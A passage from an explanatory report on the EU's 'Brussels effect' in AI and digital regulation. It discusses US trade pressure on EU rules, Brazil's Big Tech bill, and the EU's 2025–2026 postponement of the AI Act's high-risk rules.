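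ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) criticises the copying of EU law from the opposite direction. ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism". It argues that other countries feel compelled to adopt EU rules to reach the European market, and that laws modelled on the GDPR have hindered innovation in poorer countries. The cost of compliance is a fair concern for a small company with no lawyers. But "compelled" does not describe the AI laws in the table very well, since Japan declined to follow the EU, and Vietnam and Brazil changed what they borrowed.

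### American pressure on EU digital rules

The Trump administration treats many EU rules on technology as trade barriers. In a joint statement in August 2025, the US and the EU agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission said this did not open its digital laws to negotiation. That November, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called this blackmail.

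After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US trade representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral AI among the possible targets. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's platform rules, from entering the United States.

Most of this pressure concerned online platforms rather than AI safety. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior economic official, blamed the DMA for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation with the EU on AI, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*. But the threat affects the AI Act too, since the Commission has to consider tariffs on European steel when it decides whether to fine an American AI company. Other governments can see that risk, and most have less bargaining power than the EU.

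Brazil's experience suggests that American pressure does not always work. In early December 2026, its lower house had yet to vote on a bill to give the competition authority new powers over the largest technology platforms, and *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) described growing trade pressure from Washington. The house passed the bill within days. The bill could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special rules, and the Senate decides next (*Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, The Rio Times, 2026). It resembles the DMA more than the AI Act, and the lower house passed it ahead of the AI bill, which the Senate had passed two years earlier.

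### The EU's loosening of its own law

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act in a package that, according to Lawfare, also included changes to the GDPR. In *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, BISI called the proposal the most substantial revision of the Act since its adoption and linked it to industry warnings about competitiveness. The resulting law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

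American pressure was probably one of several causes of the delay. World Commerce Review cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after resistance from large technology companies, and argues that unfinished preparations were not the only reason. European companies also wanted a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. The standards were also late, which would have been a problem even without American pressure.

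The Commission defended the package as simplification rather than deregulation. It argued that companies could not reasonably follow the high-risk rules before they had the standards and guidance, and that simpler procedures would cut costs without lowering protection. This defence has some merit, because the legislators kept the main duties on providers of advanced models and let the Commission's enforcement powers begin on time. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also describes the amendments as lighter procedures combined with new limits for emerging risks, rather than simple deregulation. For instance, the version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2026 included a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people.

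Critics doubt that "simplification" is an honest description of the EU's changes. Tech Policy Press' *The Spillover Effects of EU's Digital Deregulation Agenda* argues that the EU is steadily dismantling a rights-based framework, with effects beyond its borders. The critics' case is stronger for the high-risk rules than for the rules on advanced models. A Brazilian legislator who wants to postpone similar high-risk rules can now point out that the EU postponed its own, and supporters of the rules can't yet cite any European results in reply.

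A law can still influence other countries when enforcement at home is slow. Critics also called the GDPR slow and ineffective, but regulators had imposed €6 billion in fines under it by 2026, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?*. Brazil copied much of the GDPR before regulators had issued any large fines. By then, however, the GDPR was fully in force and the EU had not begun to loosen it.

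ECDPM's *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* recommends that the EU develop digital standards jointly with countries such as India, Brazil and Japan instead of relying on others to copy its rules. This would suit governments that want to adapt European ideas, as Vietnam and Brazil have done. But it would be slower, and the EU would have to accept some rules it did not write.
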